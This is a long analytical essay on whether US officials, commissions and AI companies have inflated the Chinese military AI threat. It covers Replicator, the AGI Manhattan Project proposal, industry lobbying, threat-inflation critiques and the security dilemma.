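Chaillan announced his resignation as the Air Force's first chief software officer on September 2, 2021, in a LinkedIn post that was mostly about the Pentagon. He objected to officers with no technical background running software projects for millions of users. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he finally decided to leave after the Joint Staff asked him to deliver a first working version of its network for linking the services within four months, then told him there was no funding for it in fiscal 2022. He mentioned China mainly as a country with a much larger population, which Americans would have to beat by being smarter and faster.

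A month later Chaillan told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance" against China in 15 to 20 years and that it was "already a done deal". The interview led to headlines such as DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021). Chaillan then complained that he had been misquoted. Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021) reproduces his correction, in which he wrote "I never said we lost" but added that China was already leading in AI and cyber.

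He wanted the Pentagon to require modern software methods in new programmes and to spend less on studies and ethics. He told The Washington Times (2021) that ethics took up 50 to 60 percent of AI funding, a figure the newspaper printed without supporting data.

Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, disagreed with the Air Force software leader who had quit about China. In Government Executive's *Pentagon AI Chief Responds to USAF Software Leader Who Quit in Frustration* (2021), Groen said nobody could match the US military's tactical use of AI. He accepted that China had far more data on its own citizens, but did not think this gave it an advantage on the battlefield. Groen was defending his own organization, and neither man offered public evidence about the software in PLA units. Many Chinese experts writing at the time thought the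 United States was ahead.

Groen conceded that the Pentagon's culture had to change. Chaillan had spent three years trying to change it, so he was a good source on how slowly the Pentagon bought software. He had much less authority on the PLA, though he hinted at classified knowledge. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *Nicolas Chaillan, Former Pentagon Software Chief, on What the US Must Do* reports him as saying that American companies still led in technology but would not share it with the Pentagon. He was describing a problem of adoption, which the United States could have even if China were well behind.

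After Chaillan's warning, a senator cited his resignation at a hearing, and the Air Force secretary asked for his advice. Chaillan later founded Ask Sage, which supplies AI tools to government agencies. CyberScoop's *BigBear.ai to buy Ask Sage, strengthening security-centric AI for federal agencies* put the price at about $250 million, and the sale closed at the end of 2025. He did not yet own the company in 2021, so the sale is poor evidence about his motives then.

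### Replicator and Chinese mass

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence, announced the Replicator initiative. She wanted to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. She said they would counter China's greatest advantage, mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people" (quoted by VOA).

The Pentagon's 2020 counts of ships and missiles supported this claim. Hicks could make her case without claiming that China's AI was better, because this time the United States was the side looking for an offset, and it wanted autonomy to make up for its smaller numbers.

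The evidence was weaker for the next claim, that cheap drones could stop a larger force in the Pacific. Ukraine had shown what small drones could do on land, but a quadcopter with a 20-mile range would need a ship or aircraft to carry it most of the way across the Taiwan Strait.

In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman (2026), who was Hicks's speechwriter, describe the PLA's rapid progress as the main motive for the programme. But the team had not yet settled on drones in June 2023, when an adviser suggested making one "big bet" that would push the whole department towards reform, an idea he or she first presented as a "Trojan Horse". The danger from China was therefore used both to justify buying drones and to change how the Pentagon buys everything else.

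The team also consulted intelligence experts about wording that would have the right effect on the PLA and on allies. This was sensible if the aim was deterrence, but it means outsiders should be careful about treating such speeches as statements of what the Pentagon believed.

Hicks promised not to ask for new money for Replicator in fiscal 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). The programme cost about $1 billion over two years, some of which Congress let the Pentagon move from other accounts. At $500 million a year, it took about 0.06 percent of the defence budget, well below the estimate of about 0.5 percent that Hicks and Sherman quote. Lawmakers had trouble judging the plan because the Pentagon kept most of it secret. A member of the House Armed Services Committee complained at a hearing two months after the launch that Congress,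 industry and the public were still waiting for details.

Replicator probably missed its August 2025 deadline. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, wrote in September 2025 that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the summer, citing a former official. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, a former director of the programme, had told a public event about "hundreds of drones" delivered and "thousands more on contract". Allen may well have been the unnamed official, in which case both accounts come from the same source. The exact number is secret. Hicks and Sherman write that the programme was on track when they left office in January 2025 and that they cannot say whether it met the goal.

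Speaking to The Washington Times, some people involved blamed the shortfall on the procurement system, and others blamed officials for choosing start-ups whose products were still prototypes. One former official said the Trump administration had treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority".

Replicator fell behind schedule, but its approach continued to gain support. Hicks and Sherman estimate that Congress put between $4 billion and $8 billion into similar systems in July 2025. The Pentagon's 2027 request would also greatly enlarge the budget of the group that took over Replicator, though part of the increase comes from the change in accounting. Supporters can reasonably argue that Replicator cleared the way for larger purchases, but the Pentagon has published too little for outsiders to check whether the first $1 billion was well spent.

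### A Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a much bigger request, with far less evidence to support it. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The commission wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and wanted the secretary of defence to give the project the highest priority rating for supplies. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

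The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence of this race. In almost 800 pages he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending the American programme. He also found elementary mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. Helberg did not answer his request for comment.

Lovely's criticism is open to fair objections. A commissioner can get a product's name wrong and still be right that AGI would transform military power. Lovely also cited China's 2017 AI plan, which set fairly ordinary targets for industrial growth, but a seven-year-old public document is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. A government racing to build AGI might also not say so publicly.

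These objections show that Lovely could not rule out a Chinese race, which he did not claim to do, but they do not supply the missing evidence of one. The commissioners study China all year and would have had every reason to publish any signs of a crash programme they found. They could also have told Congress that they were guessing and that the stakes justified the guess.

Public evidence since then has mostly supported Lovely's view. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article in Transformer, reports that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI. In the five-year plan of March 2026, Beijing promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI. The article also found no concerted attempt by Beijing to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led race would probably require. Several Chinese companies say they want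 to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals.

A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) made a more modest proposal, an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" that would study AGI's effect on national security, analyse competition with China and develop countermeasures against enemy AI. Such preparation would be worth considering even if China were not racing.

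### Scale AI and the lobbying record

Scale AI prepares training data for AI models and sells software to the US military. On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. It read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code on the page linked to a letter about China's growing abilities and a five-point plan.

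Wang had good reason to say China was catching up. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model the day before, and the Pentagon later reached a similar judgment about commercial language models.

Wang had less support for his earlier claim to a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Transformer's account does not specify what kind of spending he meant. If he meant military spending, three times the Pentagon's 2024 AI request of about $1.8 billion would be $5.4 billion, twice the highest estimate researchers had published for the PLA. If he meant all spending, public and private, the claim is even harder to defend, because American companies were investing far more than Chinese ones.

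Transformer reports these warnings alongside the contracts the companies won. Scale won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $249 million in 2022, and Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Both figures are limits on what the government may order, so the companies may receive much less. Scale's agreement came three years before the advertisement, so the advertisement cannot have helped to win it, and the article does not trace any later contract to the advertisement.

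According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official eventually concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". The Review Commission's recommendation seven years later rested on much the same argument, although the article does not show that one led to the other.

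Companies have also cited China to argue for less regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, using the rivalry to argue for measures ranging from faster government purchasing to looser copyright rules for training data. A political fund started by an OpenAI founder and Andreessen Horowitz has raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

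Anthropic and Nvidia both appeal to competition with China but reach opposite conclusions about chip exports. Anthropic argues that the United States should keep advanced chips from China in order to stay ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that the United States wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's own business or outlook. Agreeing that there is a race does not settle the dispute, because Congress would still need to know what Chinese developers and the PLA gain from the chips.

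The Transformer article gives better evidence of interests and timing than of influence. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but ChatGPT and the war in Ukraine gave the Pentagon other reasons to spend more in those years. Transformer also has its own interests. It discloses that its main funder also financed CSET and RAND, two leading sources of research on the PLA, and the article calls for more cooperation with China. Its author accepts that some supporters of the race argument are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

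### The January 2026 acceleration strategy

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026, assumes that the United States leads in deploying military AI, which is nearly the opposite of Chaillan's claim. In the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, officials said the strategy would "extend our lead in military AI deployment". Hegseth aimed to remove bureaucratic obstacles and "ensure we lead in military AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

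The claim of a lead was reasonable in January, when Maven was already in wide use and no comparable Chinese system was publicly known, but the announcement did not compare the US with the PLA. Only a month earlier, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had said the department was "vastly under-utilizing AI relative to the general population", according to Nextgov's *More AI tools coming in days or weeks, Pentagon R&D chief says* (2025). The two statements are compatible because Michael was comparing the department with the American public, not the PLA.

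Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May that the strategy supported four national aims, including deterring China. He gave more weight to two other reasons for the strategy, seven years of lessons from Maven and the war with Iran.

The strategy's most important argument, as The Cipher Brief summarises it, is that moving too slowly is now more dangerous than moving imperfectly. Whether that is true depends heavily on the system. A clerk can correct a chatbot's mistake on a travel form, but a targeting program with old maps can kill people. Aaron Estes, a former intelligence official quoted in the same article, thinks the main obstacle is turning a prototype into a tool that people can trust in operations. That takes clean data, clear authority and ways to check what the system did, and some of that work is slow.

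The Cipher Brief also complains that the budget did not follow the strategy. The complaint is only partly fair, because although some agencies faced cuts, the Pentagon later requested very large sums for AI and autonomy in 2027. More immediately, the strategy merged the Pentagon's overlapping innovation offices into a group under the chief technology officer.

Critics of the Pentagon have also used the China argument. When Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, called such treatment of American AI companies "a strategic gift to Beijing".

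### Emil Michael's warning of August 2026

In late August 2026 Michael spoke about AI at an event in Washington held by the news site Breitbart. Russian state media reported that he had said China could overtake the United States. But in the Russian wording attributed to him in RIA Novosti's *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026), he says that US military and economic superiority will be in danger if the country does not lead in AI.

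Aleshin (2026) goes further in the headline *В Пентагоне признали, что Китай может обогнать США в технологической гонке*, which says the Pentagon "admitted" that China could pull ahead. Aleshin attributes the quotation to the Pentagon's official website, but it is the same conditional sentence, in which Michael described what would follow if the United States lost its lead. He did not say in that sentence that the United States was losing its lead, or when it might.

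He had given senators a similar warning in May about keeping technological dominance, according to the Department of War. The evidence in August was consistent with both the warning and a comfortable US position. Government tests that summer put the best Chinese models about half a year behind US models, and US forces had far more wartime experience with AI. The warning was reasonable because a lead of that size can disappear, but it would have been just as reasonable if the lead had been two years.

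When Michael spoke, Congress had not yet decided on the Pentagon's 2027 budget request, which included the money for drones. Other members of the administration instead used the American lead to support their arguments. In May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the two governments could have good talks about AI "because we are in the lead".

### Warning before there is proof

Advocates of US programmes have a serious argument for making their case before the evidence is complete. Hicks and Sherman describe a two-year cycle to plan and fund a programme, and another one to two years to confirm what commanders need and choose equipment to meet it. If those steps happen in sequence and the Pentagon waits for proof of a new Chinese capability, it will start buying a response three or four years after that proof arrives. Congress can add to the delay. It passed the 2024 defence budget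 six months late, and since 2011 the Pentagon has spent a total of nearly five years under temporary funding that largely froze its spending plans.

Chinese secrecy strengthens the argument for US programmes, because the PLA will not disclose most of its successes in time to inform US budget decisions. US officials were slow to anticipate both the Yuan submarine and the J-20 fighter. An official who warned about them early would have been right despite having weak evidence.

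Hicks and Sherman's favourite precedent is from 2007, when Robert Gates, then defence secretary, ordered thousands of mine-resistant vehicles against the advice of every senior official he consulted. Casualties among troops riding in them were about 75 percent lower than in the older Humvees. The case shows that a leader may need to force a decision through a slow institution. But Gates already had proof of the danger, because roadside bombs were killing American soldiers, so the case is less helpful in deciding which unproven threats justify such a decision.

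The evidence an advocate should need depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. If cheap drones had proved useless against China, Replicator would have wasted about $1 billion, though some of the equipment would have been useful elsewhere. The commissioners published a weaker case than Hicks did, but they needed a stronger one because a crash programme for AGI could cost hundreds of times as much and might persuade Beijing to start the race they thought they had seen.

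Officials can argue for US programmes without sounding more certain than they are. Chaillan could have said that the Pentagon was buying software too slowly to be sure of staying ahead, which his own experience supported. Congress could also ask anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to specify the measure and the year. Chaillan did give a rough date, as his forecast of 15 to 20 years refers to the period between 2036 and 2041.

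## Whether the threat has been inflated

Officials who warn about China before the evidence is complete may be prudent, mistaken or exaggerating. Critics of American policy think exaggeration is common and call it threat inflation. They have good examples from claims about the Chinese military, but most concern ships, aircraft and nuclear weapons, and only a few concern AI.

### What the charge has to prove

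The Cato Institute's *High Anxiety* quotes Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall's definition of threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". A critic therefore has to establish what a disinterested analyst could have concluded when the claim was made. Later events do not settle the matter, because a warning may have been a fair reading of the evidence and still proved wrong, or may have come true by luck.

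A stronger form of the charge adds that the speaker exaggerated because of an interest, such as a contract, an election or a larger budget. Almost everyone who studies the PLA for a living has such an interest, so showing that one exists isn't enough. The charge is more convincing if the speaker knew of contrary evidence and left it out, or if organizations with the same information but different interests reached different conclusions.

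Honest error is different from inflation, because an analyst who misreads a Chinese article may not mean to alarm anyone. Worst-case planning is also different, because an officer who expects 100 drones but prepares for 500 is being careful. It becomes inflation if someone presents the 500 as the forecast in a budget speech.

People can also inflate a threat without lying, by presenting a frightening possibility and leaving out how likely it is. Benjamin Friedman describes this common method in the Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*. Vice President Vance's warning about pausing AI development, quoted by Lawfare, has this form. He said Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", but in the quoted remark he does not say how likely this is.

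Friedman thinks researchers are too quick to blame threat inflation on honest misperception, partly because that explanation makes their own expertise look useful and threatens no powerful organization. He argues that leaders often mislead the public on purpose. Military programmes bring large benefits to a few organizations and spread the cost over all taxpayers, so supporters have much more reason to organize than opponents. Few outsiders can afford satellites to check the government's claims.

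This explains why inflation might be common, but it can't show that a particular claim is inflated. Friedman accepts that prudent warnings are hard to tell from exaggerated ones, especially when the speaker's job is to warn. Exporters, by contrast, may play down a threat to protect their sales. Nvidia, for instance, has an obvious reason to understate what the PLA could gain from its chips.

### Swaine and Grazier on the Chinese military

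*Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* (Swaine, 2022) makes the critics' case most fully. It was written for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy. Swaine found the Pentagon's annual China reports usually balanced, though he objected to phrases such as "staggering amounts of new military hardware". He found much worse exaggeration in Congress and among former officials and commentators.

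Swaine's best example is a September 2020 report by a House Armed Services Committee task force, which claimed a "consensus among national security experts" that China could overtake the United States in military capability "in as few as five years". He checked the footnote and found a single article in The Atlantic. The claim was poorly supported even at the time, because one magazine article cannot establish a consensus and several specialists on the PLA had published the opposite view. In December 2025, three months after the five years ran out, the Pentagon was still reporting that the PLA saw itself as the weaker side. That does not strictly refute the task force, since "could" and "as few as" are compatible with any outcome.

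Swaine also lists a dozen Chinese weaknesses, including too few tanker aircraft, trouble finding quiet American submarines, and commanders who are reluctant to delegate. But he concedes that China has reached at least rough parity in the western Pacific, where a war over Taiwan would take place. *Stop using the China 'threat' to throw more money at the Pentagon*, a summary of his case in the Quincy Institute's own magazine, Responsible Statecraft, says the PLA has "largely closed the gap" there. Swaine and the people he criticizes could agree about the balance near Taiwan and still disagree about whether China is a military threat to the world.

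Swaine barely mentions AI in his argument, beyond quoting a study of Chinese strategy that found the PLA still concentrating on informatization and treating intelligentization as "an emerging phenomenon". His paper is good evidence that Washington sometimes exaggerates the PLA's strength. That is a reason to check claims about the PLA's AI, but it doesn't show that they are exaggerated too.

*China Threat Inflation and America's Nonsensical Plans* (Grazier, 2022) makes a similar argument. Grazier, a former Marine, wrote it for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog that investigates government waste. The paper concentrates on ships, missiles, and China's economy and ageing population. The Chinese fleet had more ships than the American one but weighed less than half as much, and larger ships can fight further from home because they carry more fuel and weapons.

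Comparing tonnage is a fair response to the claim that having more ships makes a navy stronger, but it is less useful for judging a war near China's coast. Grazier points out that the Chinese fleet would have support there from land-based missiles and aircraft, and he cites war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States lost more than 900 aircraft. He calls China's strategy inherently defensive, but missiles that keep American ships away from China could also protect an invasion fleet.

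Critics can get their numbers wrong too. Grazier says the Chinese fleet has 1,000 vertical launch cells, the tubes from which warships fire missiles, while American surface ships have more than 9,000. But China had over 20 Type 052D destroyers in service by the end of 2022, and at 64 cells each, those ships alone carried more than 1,280. Some of Swaine's forecasts may also turn out to be too low. He expected China to have five or six aircraft carriers in 2035, but the Department of War now reports that the Chinese navy is aiming for nine.

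### González and Scharre on AI

The anthropologist Roberto González, who studies the Pentagon's ties with Silicon Valley, argues that Americans have overestimated Chinese AI. Of the four critics, he comes closest to saying that the technology itself has been exaggerated. Some well-known claims fit his argument, such as the unexplained $70 billion estimate of Chinese AI spending and the 2024 assertion that China was racing towards artificial general intelligence.

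Industry interests also played a part in the warnings about China. The 2021 National Security Commission on AI, which Transformer describes as "stacked with industry insiders", asked for a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. But its members' interests don't make its view of China wrong.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argues that the United States and China are competing in military AI but are not in an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more rivals increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from each other. Normal growth is about 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race is above 10 percent and sometimes as high as 25 percent.

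Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. In December 2025 he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1 percent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition".

The small share shows that AI was not driving up military budgets, but it is a weak test of whether the two countries were racing in AI. Wallace's measure is growth, and a small item can grow fast without much effect on the total. At 0.7 percent of the budget, AI spending would have had to rise about fifteen-fold in a year to push the budget up by 10 percent on its own.

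The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 makes Scharre's argument harder to apply. The $1.5 trillion total is 42 percent larger than the 2026 budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), and 5 percent of it is for drones and defences against them. That increase would be far above Wallace's threshold, but without the $350 billion that depends on reconciliation, it would be about 9 percent before inflation, just under the threshold. China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7 percent a year. On these figures, only the United States might be spending at the pace of an arms race, and much of its drone money would go to remotely piloted aircraft with little AI.

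In the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) accepts Scharre's point about military budgets but defends "arms race" as a metaphor for a wider contest to develop and adopt AI across the economy. Scharre had already granted that such a technology race might exist, so they disagree mainly about what to call it. Neither argument shows how good the PLA's AI is, because a military can be weak or dangerous whether or not it is in an arms race.

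### The bomber and missile gaps

Americans who suspect that Washington is exaggerating the threat often cite two scares from the 1950s. In July 1955 Soviet commanders flew ten new Bison bombers past foreign observers at an air show near Moscow. According to the usual account, they then flew the same ten past again with eight more, so the observers counted 28. The next year US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have about 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but it had fewer than 200.

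The missile gap followed. In August 1958 US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. In September 1961 satellite photographs helped the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four, while the United States had several dozen.

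Honest error explains part of this. The agencies had little access to Soviet factories and estimated what those factories could build, which was much more than they did build. But the US Air Force, which would receive new American bombers and missiles, usually gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. All three services had access to much the same intelligence, so the pattern is better evidence of self-interest than any one service's estimates would be.

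The missile gap is a useful but limited comparison for Chinese AI. American officials in the 1950s feared that the Soviet Union was ahead or soon would be, whereas most official assessments of AI put the United States ahead. Soviet leaders exaggerated their strength, while many Chinese officers complain in print about the PLA's weakness. Satellite photographs of launch sites eventually settled the argument about missiles, but they cannot show how many PLA brigades have working AI.

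Civilian AI is much easier to check than Soviet missiles were, because American testers can download many of the best Chinese models and try them. Their tests may expose a false claim about those models within a few weeks, but a false claim about the software in a Chinese command post could last for years.

The missile gap had become real by about 1970, when the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. People who dismissed the warnings in 1960 were right at the time, but would have been badly wrong to expect the Soviet force to stay small.

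### Three replies to the critics

Defenders of the warnings say that Chinese secrecy makes underestimates likely, because outsiders may see only part of a programme. The PLA hides many of its purchases, probably including its largest AI projects, and American analysts were late to notice some Chinese weapons.

That is true of programmes but less so of capabilities, because secrecy hides failed projects as well as successful ones. Secrecy can also lead to overestimates. During the bomber and missile gaps, American analysts could not see into Soviet factories and thought they were producing far more bombers and missiles than they were. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to widen the range of estimates, but it does not show which end is right.

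China's recent progress is a stronger argument against the claim that the threat has been inflated. After Washington restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, one analyst quoted by Kot said that Chinese companies were "basically going back to the Stone Age". A little over two years later DeepSeek released R1, and the best Chinese models have since been roughly six months to a year behind the best American ones. Anyone who dismissed a warning about Chinese language models as inflated in late 2022 would have had to reconsider.

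But this progress was in civilian models, which the PLA still has to absorb. Progress since 2022 also can't justify a claim made without evidence in 2018, though it does count against sceptics who argue from a fixed list of Chinese weaknesses.

A third reply is that underestimating the PLA is worse than overestimating it, because the United States could lose a war rather than just waste money. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied similar reasoning to the pace of American military AI, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Lawfare. Alignment here means that an AI system does what people want. Swaine thinks that exaggeration is at least as dangerous as underestimation, because it can lead to a war that neither side wanted.

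The argument from unequal costs can justify a precaution against an unlikely danger, but it does not make the danger any more likely. Suppose a $50 billion programme would prevent $2 trillion in losses if a feared Chinese weapon turned out to be real. The programme is worth buying if the chance that the weapon is real is above 2.5 percent, so an official could honestly say that the weapon probably does not exist and still ask for the money.

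Suppose that the programme also alarms Beijing and raises the chance of a war costing $10 trillion by half a percentage point. That adds $50 billion to its expected cost, so the chance that the weapon is real would have to be above 5 percent to justify the programme. These figures are invented, but anyone who argues from unequal costs should include the cost of provoking the other side.

### How a warning can help to make itself true

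Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. Robert Jervis described it in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Charles Glaser has pointed out that this is not always bad for the first state, because a less secure rival may be easier to deter. But if the rival responds with its own build-up, the two states may end up poorer, less safe or both.

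An exaggerated claim can start the cycle. For example, an American official might overstate a Chinese drone programme, and Congress might then pay for a larger American one. PLA planners see the new American drones and ask for more of their own. Two years later, American analysts find the Chinese purchase notices and cite them as proof that the official was right. The claim was false when the official made it, but by then it may be nearly true.

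The PLA follows American plans closely, and some of its writers cite the American lead to argue that China must hurry. But nobody has shown how much of China's military AI effort is a reaction to the United States. Beijing wants to be able to take Taiwan, and it would probably be buying drones and command software even if every American official described its capabilities accurately.

Scharre worries most about a race in speed. Robert Work, then deputy US defence secretary, asked how the Pentagon should respond if a rival let machines make decisions alone and they decided faster than people could, even if they decided badly. A military facing such a rival might remove its own people from decisions just to keep up. Both sides would then have less control over a war, and neither would gain a lasting advantage. Similarly, very fast automated trading has contributed to sudden stock market crashes.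 Regulators responded by requiring automatic pauses in trading, but no regulator can impose a pause on two armies.

The fear of falling behind may also lead a military to cut its tests short. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign rival was involved, so the case shows the danger of haste but not that competition with China would cause such haste.

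### Why dual-use technology makes it worse

The security dilemma is milder when each side can tell what the other's equipment is for. Fixed coastal guns do not threaten a distant country, while a fleet of landing ships might. The purpose of AI is much harder to judge because the same chips and models can serve a hospital, a bank or a missile brigade.

Kot calls the ease of telling civilian from military use "distinguishability", and argues that it depends on a country's politics and economy as well as the technology. It is low in China because of military-civil fusion and the Party's influence over private companies. American officials long tried to approve exports for civilian users in China and refuse those that would significantly help the PLA. As civilian and military users became harder to tell apart, Washington moved towards restrictions on the whole country, including the chip controls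 of October 2022.

American officials said the controls were aimed at the Chinese military. They looked to many observers like an attempt to hold back China's economy, and Beijing could easily have drawn the same conclusion. Beijing would then regard an effort to make its own advanced chips as defensive, even though Washington could see that effort as preparation for war.

Kot acknowledges that a single case study can't show how widely this explanation applies. The same difficulty arises outside China, though. Bego (2026), in a paper for Chatham House, a British research institute, finds that commercial AI companies are increasingly embedded in defence. A Chinese analyst may have no good way to find out how much of a new American data centre will serve the military.

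Inflation is also harder to prove if nobody outside China can tell which AI projects are military. A disinterested analyst would then have to accept a wide range of estimates, and an alarming figure near the top of that range might be defensible. Presenting that figure as the most likely one would be misleading.

### A test for new claims

The questions below are in order, because a speaker's interests matter only after the claim has gone beyond the evidence.

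1. **What exactly is the claim?** It should give a measure and a date. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that there are so many statistics on AI that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".
2. **What evidence existed when the speaker made it?** A purchase request, a demonstration and a system in service support very different claims.
3. **How likely does the speaker think it is?** "Could" is compatible with a chance of 2 percent or 90 percent.
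4. **Would the same evidence prove the same thing about the United States?** Swaine uses this check on a claim that China "plans" to threaten its neighbours with missiles because it has missiles that can reach them. By that reasoning, the United States plans to attack every country within range of its bases.
5. **Do people with different interests agree?** If only those who would gain from the claim believe it, an interest becomes a more plausible explanation.

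Suppose an American general tells Congress after this month's Zhuhai air show that China has overtaken the United States in AI drone swarms, and asks for money to catch up. The general has not explained how that lead is measured. If the evidence is a display and a state television broadcast, it shows that Chinese engineers have built something, but not that it works under jamming or that ordinary units have it. Nobody would accept an American manufacturer's video as proof that US forces had such a swarm. The general's claim would go beyond the public evidence, even though China may well be ahead in producing drones.

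That would support the weaker charge of inflation. The general's request for money would not be enough to support the stronger charge, because an honest officer who believed the claim would make the same request. A critic would need to find, for example, that the general's staff had reported doubts about the swarm and that the general left them out. If the general had classified evidence, members of Congress could ask to see it in a closed session, but outsiders could not settle the question.

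The same questions apply to claims that the Chinese threat is exaggerated. A critic who dismisses the swarm because the PLA has not fought a war since 1979 is also judging it without examining it.
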